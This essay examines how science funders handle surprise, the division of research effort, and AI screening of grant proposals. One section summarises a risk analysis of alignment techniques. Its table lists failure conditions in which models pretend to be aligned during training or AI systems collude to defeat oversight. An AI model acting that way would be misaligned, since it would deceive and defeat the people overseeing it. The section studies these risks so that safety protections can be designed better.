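The data cover 90,962 grants and 1,251,826 grant-publication pairs. To check the algorithm, two experts classified a small sample by hand, using a different list of diseases. They agreed with it on 18 of 19 pairs it had marked as unexpected, but also found a mismatch in 4 of the 19 pairs it had marked as expected.

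So the labels do pick up real differences in subject, but a difference in subject doesn't show that anyone made a discovery. A team testing a diabetes drug may have planned from the start to report its effects on the heart without mentioning this in the proposal's abstract. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators or anyone else in the field. The measure also doesn't assess the quality of the off-target part of a paper.

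Many papers acknowledge more than one grant, which probably inflates the numbers. The 1.25 million grant-publication pairs include only 715,961 different publications. If a paper acknowledges a cancer grant and a diabetes grant, the study compares it with each one separately, so the diabetes content can count as unexpected for the cancer grant. But the average publication appeared only 3.4 years after its grant began, so the study misses uses that take decades to emerge.

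There is no sign that the most influential papers stray furthest from their grants, as one might expect if the best discoveries came from work outside the original plan. When Aslan and colleagues looked only at the most cited 10%, 5% or 1% of publications, the results changed by 1.4% at most.

In a narrower study, *Cross-disease spillover from research funding* (2024), Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues followed grants for four diseases from the world's largest biomedical funders. In most of the 337,573 pairs of grants and publications, the publication related to a different disease from the grant. How often this spillover occurred, and in which direction, varied between what they call "rich" and "poor" diseases. It is reassuring that the results agree with the larger study, though Yaqub worked on both.

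In medicine at least, these counts are hard to reconcile with Weinberg's view that unrelated research rarely produces useful results. They don't confirm Polanyi's view that the benefits of science are unpredictable either, because research can cross from one category to another in a predictable way. About 87% of the publications in Aslan's data still shared at least one category with the grant, so most research does roughly what its funder paid for and something else as well.

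### Surprises from targeted calls

Aslan and colleagues found that publications from RFA grants were slightly more likely than those from other grants to have at least one unexpected category, the opposite of what we would expect if targeting suppressed surprises. The difference was 4.4 percentage points, or 4.7 after merging similar categories, adjusting for the grant's size, number of categories, institute and starting year, and for the delay before publication. The NIH's standard investigator-initiated grants, known as R01s, were about 6 points less likely than other grants to produce an unexpected category.

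The RFA difference is small and the study is descriptive, so it doesn't show that targeting causes surprises. Part of the difference reflects the kinds of grant that RFAs tend to use, such as large cooperative projects. Adjusting for the main types of grant reduces the difference to 2.8 points, or 2.6 after merging. The difference also appears among R01s alone, some of which respond to RFAs.

Aslan and colleagues do not establish the reason. One possibility is that, because scientists are hard to move to a new topic, some applicants stretch a project to fit a call, win the money, and then drift back towards their earlier interests. The resulting papers would look unexpected next to the grant but would be the researchers' usual work. That would reflect a failure of targeting more than serendipity. Another possibility is that calls bring together people from different fields, who then find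 uses for each other's results. The first explanation seems at least as likely, but the data can't distinguish between the two.

Either way, the result weakens Van Slyke's case against targeting. Important findings may well come from the bypaths, but that is an argument against targeted calls only if open grants produce more of them, and on this measure they don't. The question matters more now because RFAs grew from 2% of NIH grants in 1985 to over 25% by 2015.

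A funder who names a topic also leaves researchers much freedom in how they study it. Many scientists had measured how well bacteria survive ultraviolet light, but always under the same carefully controlled lighting, so they missed that daylight changes the result. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco noticed the effect because they were less tidy and sometimes left their plates near the window. A funder could have named that topic without affecting where anyone put the plates, but detailed rules about method would probably have done more harm.

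### Which surprises get followed up

A targeted grant may have more influence on whether researchers pursue an odd finding than on whether they notice it. Suppose a team funded to study malaria finds one compound that kills the parasite in an unfamiliar way and another that shrinks tumours. It can pursue the first on its existing grant and cite the results when it applies for renewal. To pursue the second, it needs a tolerant funder or a new one. The team might publish a short paper about the tumours and go back to malaria, and that paper would still count as unexpected in Aslan's data.

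Surprises that researchers drop before publication don't appear in the data. Yaqub describes a master's student named Scott who observed that a pancreatic secretion controls how the body uses sugar. Scott's supervisor dismissed the observation and edited the article before it came out. Years later, after others had developed insulin, the supervisor wrote to Scott and accepted much of the blame.

Interviews can reveal some of what publications leave out. Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* describes interviews with 21 biomedical researchers in several countries about how their work changed between the grant and the publication. Almost all brought up serendipity, and several said it often began with a failure. One described collaborations as "where a lot of the magic happens", because people share data and expertise and meet by chance.

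Other changes of topic were unrelated to discovery. Several interviewees mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had moved them onto COVID-19. A paper from such a move would look like a spillover from malaria funding, although it resulted from an emergency reassignment.

Many of those who had changed direction said they could do so because their funding gave them some "protected space". The type of grant mattered, and so did the funder's attitude to changes midway through a project. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the end of their track, and others to jeeps, which can explore the landscape. As with the Howard Hughes appointments, this flexibility is separate from the choice of topic. Twenty-one interviews can't show how common any of these experiences are, and people who managed to change course may remember their freedom better than their luck.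 Coburn suggests that funders test the effect of flexibility by comparing ordinary grants with ones that encourage researchers to follow the work wherever it leads.

Researchers' freedom to pursue unexpected findings also depends on the disease they study. Coburn found that those working on diseases of low-income countries may lack the reagents or trained colleagues needed to change direction, although flexible grants to build local capacity can help. Unexpected findings are therefore probably easier to pursue when they lead towards a well-funded disease than when they lead away from one. This makes spillovers an unreliable way to help neglected diseases. Coburn and colleagues argue that these diseases need more money, but that this may not be enough to align research with health needs, because so much of what the money pays for ends up in work on other diseases.

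## When a spread of approaches beats the best single bet

Nobody can plan a spillover, but a funder can guard against picking the wrong approach to a problem by supporting several at once. The drawback is that each researcher working on the second-best approach is one fewer working on the best.

Kitcher (1990), a philosopher of science, asks in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* when a community should accept this drawback. He imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so every chemist uses X-rays. But only model-building could have revealed the structure, so they still have not found it.

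No individual chemist made a mistake. But a "philosopher-monarch" who controlled the whole workforce would have put some of them on models. Kitcher describes each method by a return function, which gives the chance that the method delivers an answer if $n$ people work on it. The simplest version is

$$p\,(1-e^{-kn})$$

where $p$ is the chance that the method can work at all and $k$ measures how quickly it responds to effort. The first few people add a lot to the chance of success. Later ones add less and less, and no number of people can raise it above $p$.

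### Ten researchers and two methods

Suppose ten researchers share a problem. Method A is viable with probability 0.6 and method B with probability 0.3, independently of each other. If a method is viable, each person working on it has a 0.3 chance of cracking the problem. With $n$ people on A and the rest on B, the chance that at least one person succeeds is

$$1-\bigl[1-0.6\,(1-0.7^{\,n})\bigr]\bigl[1-0.3\,(1-0.7^{\,10-n})\bigr]$$

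The first bracket is the chance that everyone on A fails, and the second is the chance that everyone on B fails.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.583 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.614 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.632 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.639 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.637 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.624 |

The best split is seven people on A and three on B, even though B is half as likely to be viable. Once nine people are working on A, a tenth adds only 0.007 to the chance of success. The same person would add 0.038 by working on B, because B might work when A doesn't.

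A funder with a small budget may be right to concentrate it on one approach. With four researchers or fewer, all of them should work on A, because that approach still has enough useful work for them all.

Ranking the methods one by one would never produce the seven-three split. One researcher has a 0.18 chance of success on A and 0.09 on B, while ten researchers have a 0.583 chance on A and 0.292 on B. A ranks first whatever the size of the team, so a panel that scored applications separately and funded them in order would give all ten grants to A. To reach the best split, the panel would have to consider how much each grant adds to the overall chance of success, given the grants it has already decided to make.

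This all depends on the two methods failing for different reasons. Suppose B is viable only if A is, perhaps because both rely on the same unproven assumption. The separate probabilities are still 0.6 and 0.3, but if A isn't viable, the researchers on B can't succeed either. The seven-three split then gives 0.567, which is worse than putting everyone on A.

| How the methods are related | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B |
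|---|---|---|
| At most one of them is viable | 0.583 | 0.748 |
| Each is viable independently of the other | 0.583 | 0.639 |
| B is viable only where A is | 0.583 | 0.567 |

Kitcher made the assumption in the first row, that both methods can't succeed, to simplify the algebra. For $N$ researchers, it puts the best number on the more promising method at

$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

which comes to about six in this example. Kitcher adds that the conclusions are qualitatively similar without the assumption. That is true here if the methods are independent, but not if the second depends on the first.

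The best division of effort also depends on how each method's returns change as more people work on it. Some methods achieve little until enough people join, then improve quickly before levelling off. Kitcher finds that the community should divide if each method needs less than half the community to reach its full potential, but should put everyone on the more promising method if a single method could absorb them all. A small investment in a method that needs one very large machine, for instance, may not be worthwhile.

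Kitcher also considers rival theories, where the cost of backing the wrong one can be high. Suppose that exactly one of two theories is true, with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and that there are enough people to give both a proper trial. Backing only the first theory gains $u_1$ if it is true and loses $u_1$ if it is false. Dividing the community gains a smaller amount, $u_2$, if the true theory overcomes its current problems, which happens with probability $p$, and otherwise gains nothing. Dividing is better when

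$$p\,u_2>(q_1-q_2)\,u_1$$

If the odds are 55 to 45, the left side only has to exceed a tenth of $u_1$. An urgent need for results raises $u_1$ relative to $u_2$, which strengthens the case for a single bet.

### Why anyone would work on the worse method

Even if everyone can see that three people should work on B, each of them may prefer to work on A. One answer is that scientists can believe one theory while working on another. Kitcher objects that someone who only wants to hold true beliefs has little reason to spend a career on an idea that is probably false. That choice starts to make sense only when they consider what their colleagues are working on.

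Ambition may spread researchers across methods instead. A prize for solving the problem, with everyone on the successful method equally likely to win it, would give each person in the ten-researcher example a 0.058 chance when all ten are on A. Someone who moved to B alone would have a 0.09 chance, so they would gain by moving. A second person would also gain by moving, but a third would not. The community settles with eight on A and two on B, which gives it a 0.632 chance of success, very close to the highest possible.

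Like Kitcher's, this calculation ignores the possibility that both methods work. Once that possibility is included, the result can disappear. If everyone who solves the problem is equally likely to be first, the lone researcher on B sometimes loses the prize to someone on A. That lowers the lone researcher's chance of winning to 0.053, so nobody leaves A. Competition can spread researchers out, but whether it does depends on details that a funder would find hard to check.

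It may also fail when a method needs many people working on it, since one person who switches to it alone achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can switch a whole group at once, which makes "a certain amount of local autocracy" useful.

Scientists already have a prize of this kind in the priority rule, which gives the credit to whoever makes a discovery first and very little to those close behind. Strevens (2003) argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that the rule helps allocate people efficiently among research programmes, especially where a second success would add little to the first. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) later examined ways the rule might fall short.

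Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, raised a more basic problem, which is that Kitcher and Strevens assume every scientist knows what all the others are working on. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects. The projects had equal payoffs and equal maximum chances of success, but one needed more people to reach its maximum. Each scientist's reward depended on how much they added to their project's chance of success. When the scientists could all see each other's choices, most worked on the harder project because the easier one already had enough people.

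The simulation then placed the scientists at random on a surface of 35 by 35 units and limited how far each could see. At a radius of 12 units, which still covers more than a third of the surface, a majority chose the easier project. Below 7 units, nobody chose the harder one. This is probably because a scientist who sees 60 colleagues reasons as if there were only 60 in the field, in which case the easier project would still need help. The exact thresholds depend on how densely the scientists are packed.

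This is a problem for Polanyi's account of science as well, because his puzzle-solvers can adjust to one another only while they can see one another's work. It also gives funders a possible role that doesn't require them to know which method is best. A funder that receives applications from across a field can see crowding that the applicants can't.

### How long to keep the alternatives

Kitcher's model concerns how to divide researchers among methods at one moment. But a community also learns as it goes, and it should eventually stop funding the method that isn't working. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in 2010 and said a community needs "transient diversity", a variety of approaches that it keeps for a time before converging on one.

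In Zollman's model, a group of scientists repeatedly choose between two methods whose success rates differ by only 0.001. Each scientist holds two numbers for each method, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and expects it to succeed at a rate of

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

In every round, scientists make 1,000 attempts with whichever method they expect to do better. They then look at their own results and those of colleagues they are connected to. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, $\alpha$ becomes $\alpha+s$ and $\beta$ becomes $\beta+n-s$, so larger starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make a belief harder to shift.

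Once everyone has dropped a method, nobody learns anything more about it. Suppose a scientist expects method A to succeed 25% of the time and method B 75% of the time, when the true rates are 80% for A and 75% for B. B's results keep matching expectations, so the scientist keeps using it and never tries A, the better method.

Zollman compared groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results with groups arranged in a ring, where each scientist saw only the results of two neighbours. The ring was slower but settled on the better method more often. In the fully connected group, a run of unlucky results could lead everyone to abandon the better method at once. In the ring, only a few people saw those results, and the others kept using the method long enough for its results to improve.

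Stubbornness had a similar effect. Scientists who started with very firm beliefs could share all their results without abandoning a method too early. Combining firm beliefs with sparse communication was worse than either alone, because some groups were still divided after 10,000 rounds.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran this type of model with a much wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was very hard, the group was small and each round produced little data. In one case, ten scientists made 1,000 attempts per round, and the worse method had a success rate of 0.5. Raising the better method's rate from 0.501 to 0.51 reduced the ring's advantage to less than 2 percentage points, and the advantage had disappeared by 0.525.

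Larger groups gained little from having fewer connections, even on the hardest problem. With 100 scientists, the ring found the better method 100% of the time, compared with 99.12% for the fully connected group, but it took 1,977 rounds instead of about 20. Few funders would accept a hundredfold delay for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in these simulations, so it might persist at a size too small to detect. They say they can't tell which real communities, if any, fall in the range where it matters. In a related model, fully connected groups did better than rings when scientists often tried the method they thought was worse, and this difference also faded as the problem got easier.

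The historical evidence for Zollman's mechanism is weaker than it first appeared. Zollman illustrated the mechanism with research on stomach ulcers, which bacteria often cause. In 1954 a prominent gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in samples from more than 1,000 people, but he used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly. In the usual account, his widely read study led researchers to abandon the bacterial explanation for about 30 years.

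Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021, *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a derivative. Researchers seem to have lost interest in bacteria well before Palmer could have discouraged them, though the search may have missed some work because it covered only one database and one language. Radomski and colleagues also note that wide circulation gives critics more chances to catch a mistake, and they doubt that historians will easily find a better example.

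I would be a mistake to conclude from Zollman's model that scientists should share less.

Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as having some scientists keep testing the less promising method or requiring more data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. Both keep alternatives under consideration without hiding good evidence from anyone.

The claim that groups need transient diversity has held up better. Rosenstock and colleagues found this need in all the models they discuss. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many apparently different ways of improving group decisions, including slow-changing habits, noisy communication and sparse networks, work by increasing transient diversity. A shared AI adviser could plausibly reduce that diversity, which is relevant to a 2026 simulation of AI advice.

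Models that treat research as a search across a landscape give more qualified support for a spread of approaches. Pöyhönen (2017), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found that a mixture of learning strategies helps only when the problem is hard enough. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, argue that an influential model of this kind, by Weisberg and Muldoon, does not show that dividing labour has any epistemic benefit.

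### Do alignment techniques fail together?

In alignment research, shared failure affects safety directly. Developers increasingly rely on "defence in depth", which means using several protections so that one can hold when another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this depends on the protections failing independently. If ten layers each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as for a single layer.

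Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If there is a 1% chance of some condition that defeats every layer at once, the ten layers fail together at least 1% of the time, which is 100 million times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques. Three of them adjust a model using feedback or examples from a supervisor:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training steers it towards the ones they prefer.
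- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses an AI evaluator, guided by written principles, for some or all of the ratings.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers then train a stronger system on the combined result. In representation engineering, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

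They then asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail.

| Condition | Techniques at risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can't or won't bear the extra cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
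| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

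The three supervised techniques are easy to add to current training methods, and they share almost all their weaknesses. Every condition that threatens human feedback also threatens AI feedback, which has the added risk of collusion. This resembles the case in which B is viable only where A is. If the table is right, a funder that divided its money between human and AI feedback would gain little extra protection.

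The overlap may be smaller than the table suggests, because some rows combine different problems. Human feedback fails at very high capabilities because people can no longer judge the outputs. AI feedback could fail if capabilities jump so far between generations that the old evaluator can't judge the new model. If capabilities rose gradually to a very high level, AI feedback might still work after human feedback had failed.

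Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because only dangerous generalization from training clearly threatens both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though they note that whether debate works in practice is still an open question.

They also favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification, which have few weaknesses in the table apart from their cost. Their case for iterated amplification is weaker than the table suggests, because they mark it there as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion but write in their analysis that the AI systems working on different subtasks may be prone to both. Counting those would raise its weaknesses from two to four. They are also inconsistent about representation engineering, which they mark as vulnerable to dangerous generalization in the table and the detailed analysis but not in the closing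 discussion.

Dung and Mai describe their conceptual analysis as exploratory and highly uncertain. It includes no experiments and no estimates of how likely each condition is. They count something as a failure mode if it creates a "non-negligible chance" of failure, so two techniques can share a failure mode and still fail at quite different times. The sample leaves out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may fail for other reasons.

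They argue that funders should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances to a more reliable one that fails alongside the existing protections. This advice follows from the arithmetic even if some entries in the table are wrong. Suppose the existing protection fails 10% of the time. One new technique fails 5% of the time, but only when the existing protection also fails. Another fails 30% of the time, independently. Adding the first leaves a 5% chance that both protections fail, while adding the second leaves a 3% chance. A panel that scored each technique by its own failure rate would choose the first.

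## How AI systems score proposals and choose questions

An AI system that scores proposals one at a time misses what each project would add to the others, as does a panel that works the same way. Funders are still interested in using AI, mainly because of their workload. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. If both figures cover the same schemes, an applicant's chance of success fell by about 70%. AI may have added to the problem by making applications easier to write, though Salmon (2026), in *The challenges of grant assessment reform*, also points to tighter budgets.

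### From a proposal to a rejection

A screening system usually reads the text of the application, and this tends to favour projects that are ready to start. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two researchers who study AI-driven news systems. One wants to know how these systems serve a language with few speakers that has no dataset or agreed measure of success. The other studies a widely used English-language system and already has preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible, but if panels keep funding the project that is readier to start, nobody ever builds the dataset for the first language. An AI system that applies the same criterion would make the same choice.

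The next step depends on what the developers trained the system to predict. A system trained on past panel decisions will at best reproduce the panels' choices, including their mistakes.

A system can instead learn from the results of past projects. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which conventional machine learning predicted several measures of project success at Fermilab, an American physics laboratory. But rejected projects have no results, so such a system learns only from projects that somebody chose to support. If it learns from citations, it will probably also give lower scores to researchers who change topic, whose papers, Hill and colleagues found, are cited less.

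Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, for a less specific purpose, first to predict text and then to give answers that people prefer. A funder can describe its criteria in the instructions and ask for a score without training the model on grant decisions. The model has presumably learned what reviewers tend to praise, but nobody has trained it on which projects turned out well.

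Finally, the funder has to turn scores into decisions. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that screened entries to social-innovation challenges by giving each one a "passing probability" and then sorting them into pass, fail and "to review". The cutoffs in such a system matter as much as the scores, because they determine how many applications people will look at closely.

### Six models and 2,267 applications

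Thelwall and colleagues tested how well six open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run, can score grant applications. They used 2,267 applications to four open calls in 2023 from the UK research councils for economic and social science and for engineering and physical science. UKRI required open-weight models so that the confidential applications never left its secure system.

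The researchers gave each model the funder's published criteria and asked it to score every application several times, with slightly different wording each time. They averaged the scores. The best model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times.

The raw scores were of little use because every model gave higher scores than the reviewers and spread them less widely. In one call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. The researchers therefore compared rankings, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

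A small difference in score can change an application's rank considerably. If one of Gemma's ten scores for the application had been a point higher, its average would have risen by 0.1, or about a third of a standard deviation. Near the middle of the ranking, that is enough to overtake about 13% of the other applications.

| Rank correlation | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B and the average human score | 0.26 | 0.17 |
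| Gemma 3 27B and one person's score | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One person's score and another's | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The fair comparison is between the second and third rows, where the model agreed with a reviewer slightly less than another reviewer did. The 0.26 in the first row is higher than the 0.24 in the last, but this doesn't show that the model did better than a reviewer. Averaging several people's scores removes some of their random error, which makes the average easier to match than any one score.

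The gap was much larger for panel members, who scored only the applications that had passed the first round. This is partly because they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments, which the model had not. Two people who have read the same reviews will tend to agree, so 0.38 overstates how much panel members would agree independently.

If the reviewers' average score is correct, Gemma would pick the better of two applications 57% to 61% of the time, depending on the call, compared with 50% by guessing.

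Several features of the test probably worsened the models' results. The models were given only the sections on the project's vision and approach, but still had to apply criteria on team, ethics and budget. They were also small or medium-sized, and much stronger models exist in late 2026. But Gemma 3 came out in 2025, two years after these calls, so its training text could have included later work on the same topics. A model that screens new applications would not have that advantage.

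Giving a model more of an application's text does not necessarily improve its scoring. In an earlier study, Thelwall and Ulf Sandström tested Gemma on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. Its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the expert scores when the input was only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it was the full text. The sample is small, so the difference could be due to chance.

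Thelwall and colleagues conclude that the models are too weak to replace experts on the final panel. They suggest a model might flag the weakest applications for quick rejection, replace one reviewer at the first stage, or replace a lottery where funders already use one. They also think people may be more open than models to proposals about emerging problems, such as a new virus, and warn that leaving the decision entirely to models could make research slower to respond.

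### What the rejected half would contain

A correlation of 0.26 is hard to interpret, so suppose that a funder has 1,000 applications and rejects the 500 with the lowest AI scores. Assume that merit and score together follow a normal distribution with correlation $r$. If an application's merit is $x$ standard deviations above average, the chance that its score falls in the bottom half is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{r\,x}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

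where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. With $r=0.26$, averaging this over the top tenth of applications gives 0.32. The funder would reject 32 of the best 100 applications before anyone read them. Rejecting half at random would lose 50.

Quickly rejecting only the weakest applications is much easier to defend than rejecting half of all applications, because the funder loses far fewer of the best ones. If it rejected only the 100 applications with the lowest scores, it would lose about 4 of the best 100, but it would save its reviewers a tenth of their work instead of half.

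Assuming a normal distribution is a convenience, but a more serious problem is that 0.26 measures agreement with reviewers, whose average score is a noisy stand-in for merit. If each reviewer sees the true merit plus an independent random error, the correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers implies a correlation of $\sqrt{0.24}\approx 0.49$ between each reviewer and merit. Gemma's correlation with a single reviewer was 0.186 before rounding, which implies a correlation with merit of $0.186/0.49\approx 0.38$.

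| Who screens out the bottom half | Correlation with merit | Lost from the best 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choice) | 0 | 50 |
| Gemma, if the reviewers' average is merit | 0.26 | 32 |
| Gemma, if reviewers make independent errors | 0.38 | 24 |
| One reviewer, if reviewers make independent errors | 0.49 | 17 |

The true loss could also be more than a third. Reviewers may share some biases, such as a preference for familiar methods or fluent writing, and a model could easily have learned the same biases. Its agreement with reviewers would then partly reflect what they have in common.

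A model is also likely to reject good proposals less randomly than a lottery does. An applicant who loses a lottery can enter again next year with the same chance as everyone else, but a good proposal of a kind the model undervalues will probably fail every time, at every funder that uses the same model.

### The CRANE call

In 2026 a British research network used AI to make a cut of this size. In June, CRANE, which UKRI funds to strengthen cyber security research, invited proposals for short pilot projects. It offered about £580,000 in total, with up to £50,000 per project. In September, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI had rejected half the applications before any person saw them. After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to reassess all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant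 proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026).

In the call document, CRANE (2026) gave applicants some warning by stating that it might use AI tools in "initial assessment". It also stated that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. Using AI to reject half the proposals can satisfy all of these conditions. The rejected proposals had no reviewers to hold accountable, and the panel could still rank the proposals that reached it.

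The same document welcomed "speculative and adventurous proposals" and told the panel to consider the balance of topics across the portfolio. But the panel could only balance the applications it received, so if the tool had rejected every proposal on one topic, the panel would have had to go back to the rejected half to correct this. One of the suggested research topics was how to avoid automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated judgments too readily.

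Gemma's accuracy in the UKRI study is not evidence of how accurate CRANE's tool was. But a funder that uses such a tool to reject half its applicants should know roughly how many good proposals it will lose, and be able to tell applicants.

UKRI's own plans are more cautious. In September 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to grant assessment, meant to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. Its staff will test an initial triage in which they can reject applications themselves. UKRI will first try AI on past applications, comparing its conclusions with the decisions people made. It also promised to keep human judgment central to funding decisions.

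A retrospective trial puts no applicant at risk, but it can only show how closely AI matches past panels' decisions. Where the AI and the panel disagree, the data won't show which was right, because most projects the panel rejected never happened. To find out, a funder would have to support some of the projects on which they disagree and wait for the results.

The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" uses an algorithm to look for immature proposals before peer review. *AI-assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the algorithm suggests proposals for removal to a human overseer, who decides whether to reject them. How much protection this gives depends on whether the overseer reads the proposals and is willing to disagree with the algorithm. An overseer with hundreds of suggestions to check and a few minutes for each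 could approve nearly all the suggested removals.

### Consensus review and unconventional proposals

The White House science office has criticized peer review for reasons that also apply to AI screening. Its director, Michael Kratsios, made these criticisms in a July 2026 report to the president, *Science: A New Golden Age*. He argues that consensus-based review often favours incremental research and established programmes, according to IANS's *White House unveils science funding overhaul* (2026). He also thinks traditional review puts bold ideas from individual researchers at a disadvantage, according to the American Institute of Physics' news service.

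Kratsios wants AI at the centre of scientific discovery, but one of the main ideas for changing peer review relies on individual people. Under a "golden ticket" scheme, a single technical reviewer at an agency could recommend an unconventional proposal that a panel might reject. AIP reports that the US National Science Foundation is piloting the scheme in its technology directorate.

Suppose three reviewers give proposal A scores of 6, 6 and 1 out of 6, and proposal B scores of 5, 5 and 4. B would normally rank higher because its average is 4.7, against 4.3 for A. A golden ticket lets one of the reviewers who gave A a 6 get it funded anyway. An AI system that predicts the average score would also rank B higher, and might do so before either of those reviewers had read A.

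The White House's *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes the aim as moving beyond "slow consensus peer review". Slowness and consensus are separate problems. AI screening could make review much faster while making it harder for a proposal with only one enthusiastic supporter to get through.

Criticism of panels can also be used to justify very different replacements. The day after the report came out, Kratsios faced questions in Congress about a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which proposals receive federal money. Thousands of scientists had objected to the rule. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that Kratsios defended it by pointing to a decline in grants for groundbreaking ideas. A golden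 ticket gives discretion to a technical reviewer, while the rule would give it to an appointee who may know little about the subject. The evidence that panels are too conservative doesn't show that either the reviewer or the appointee would choose better.

### When the agent picks the question

Screening can only remove questions that people have proposed. In Fujimura's study, a coding agent chose its own question within a broad area, which gives some idea of what an AI system would propose. Fujimura fixed the instructions after a pilot and reported every run that followed, so nobody could pick out the best papers. The final count of five runs includes the pilot. Fujimura had planned to leave it out but changed the plan after seeing three later results, and disclosed this in the paper.

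The agent began by writing down the first three questions it generated, and its instructions capped their scores for non-obviousness. It then listed at least six technologies that had first become possible around 2024 or later, and looked for fields outside computer science where each would let someone make a judgment they couldn't make before. This produced at least twelve more questions. The agent checked them against six tests, scored those that passed, and chose the question with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

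Before scoring, the six tests removed questions if the agent could not get hold of the technology or its outputs, or if there was no public data to check the AI's judgments against. Feasibility did not count towards the total, so the scoring appears to reward originality, but only among the questions that passed these tests.

Across the five runs the agent produced 77 candidate questions, and all of them concerned society or the environment, as the instructions had hinted. More than half were about the environment, disasters and water, or food and agriculture. Only seven were about health. It then completed these studies:

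| Question the agent chose | What it found |
|---|---|
| Can corrected satellite data reveal one-year changes in US tree cover? | The corrections gave no consistent improvement |
| How much do forecasts for single sites reveal about several sites getting too hot together? | Little, unless forecasters publish further summary figures |
| Does revisiting the same places improve estimates of changing crop diversity in Switzerland? | Yes, but simply predicting no change was more accurate |
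| Can a different choice of training points help to map small US wetlands? | Satellite embeddings helped in the planned test, but not reliably elsewhere |
| Do satellite embeddings help to match wetlands with similar water patterns? | Not established |

Four of the five studies used satellite embeddings, which are compact numerical summaries of satellite images. In every run, the agent listed the same set of embeddings, AlphaEarth, and the same weather model, and the first question it came up with was about heat. The last two studies also used the same inventory of American wetlands. The runs were separate, though only the agent's instructions stopped it from reading earlier files.

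Fujimura attributes the repetition partly to the procedure, because few new technologies come with both open outputs and public data for checking them. In one run, the agent dropped the question with the second-highest score, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it could not access the software. Trattner and LaRosa's researcher would have had the same trouble, since there is no data to check an answer against for a language without a dataset. It makes sense for a system that must finish in 12 hours on a laptop to avoid such questions, but if every researcher avoids them for the same reason, nobody will create the missing data.

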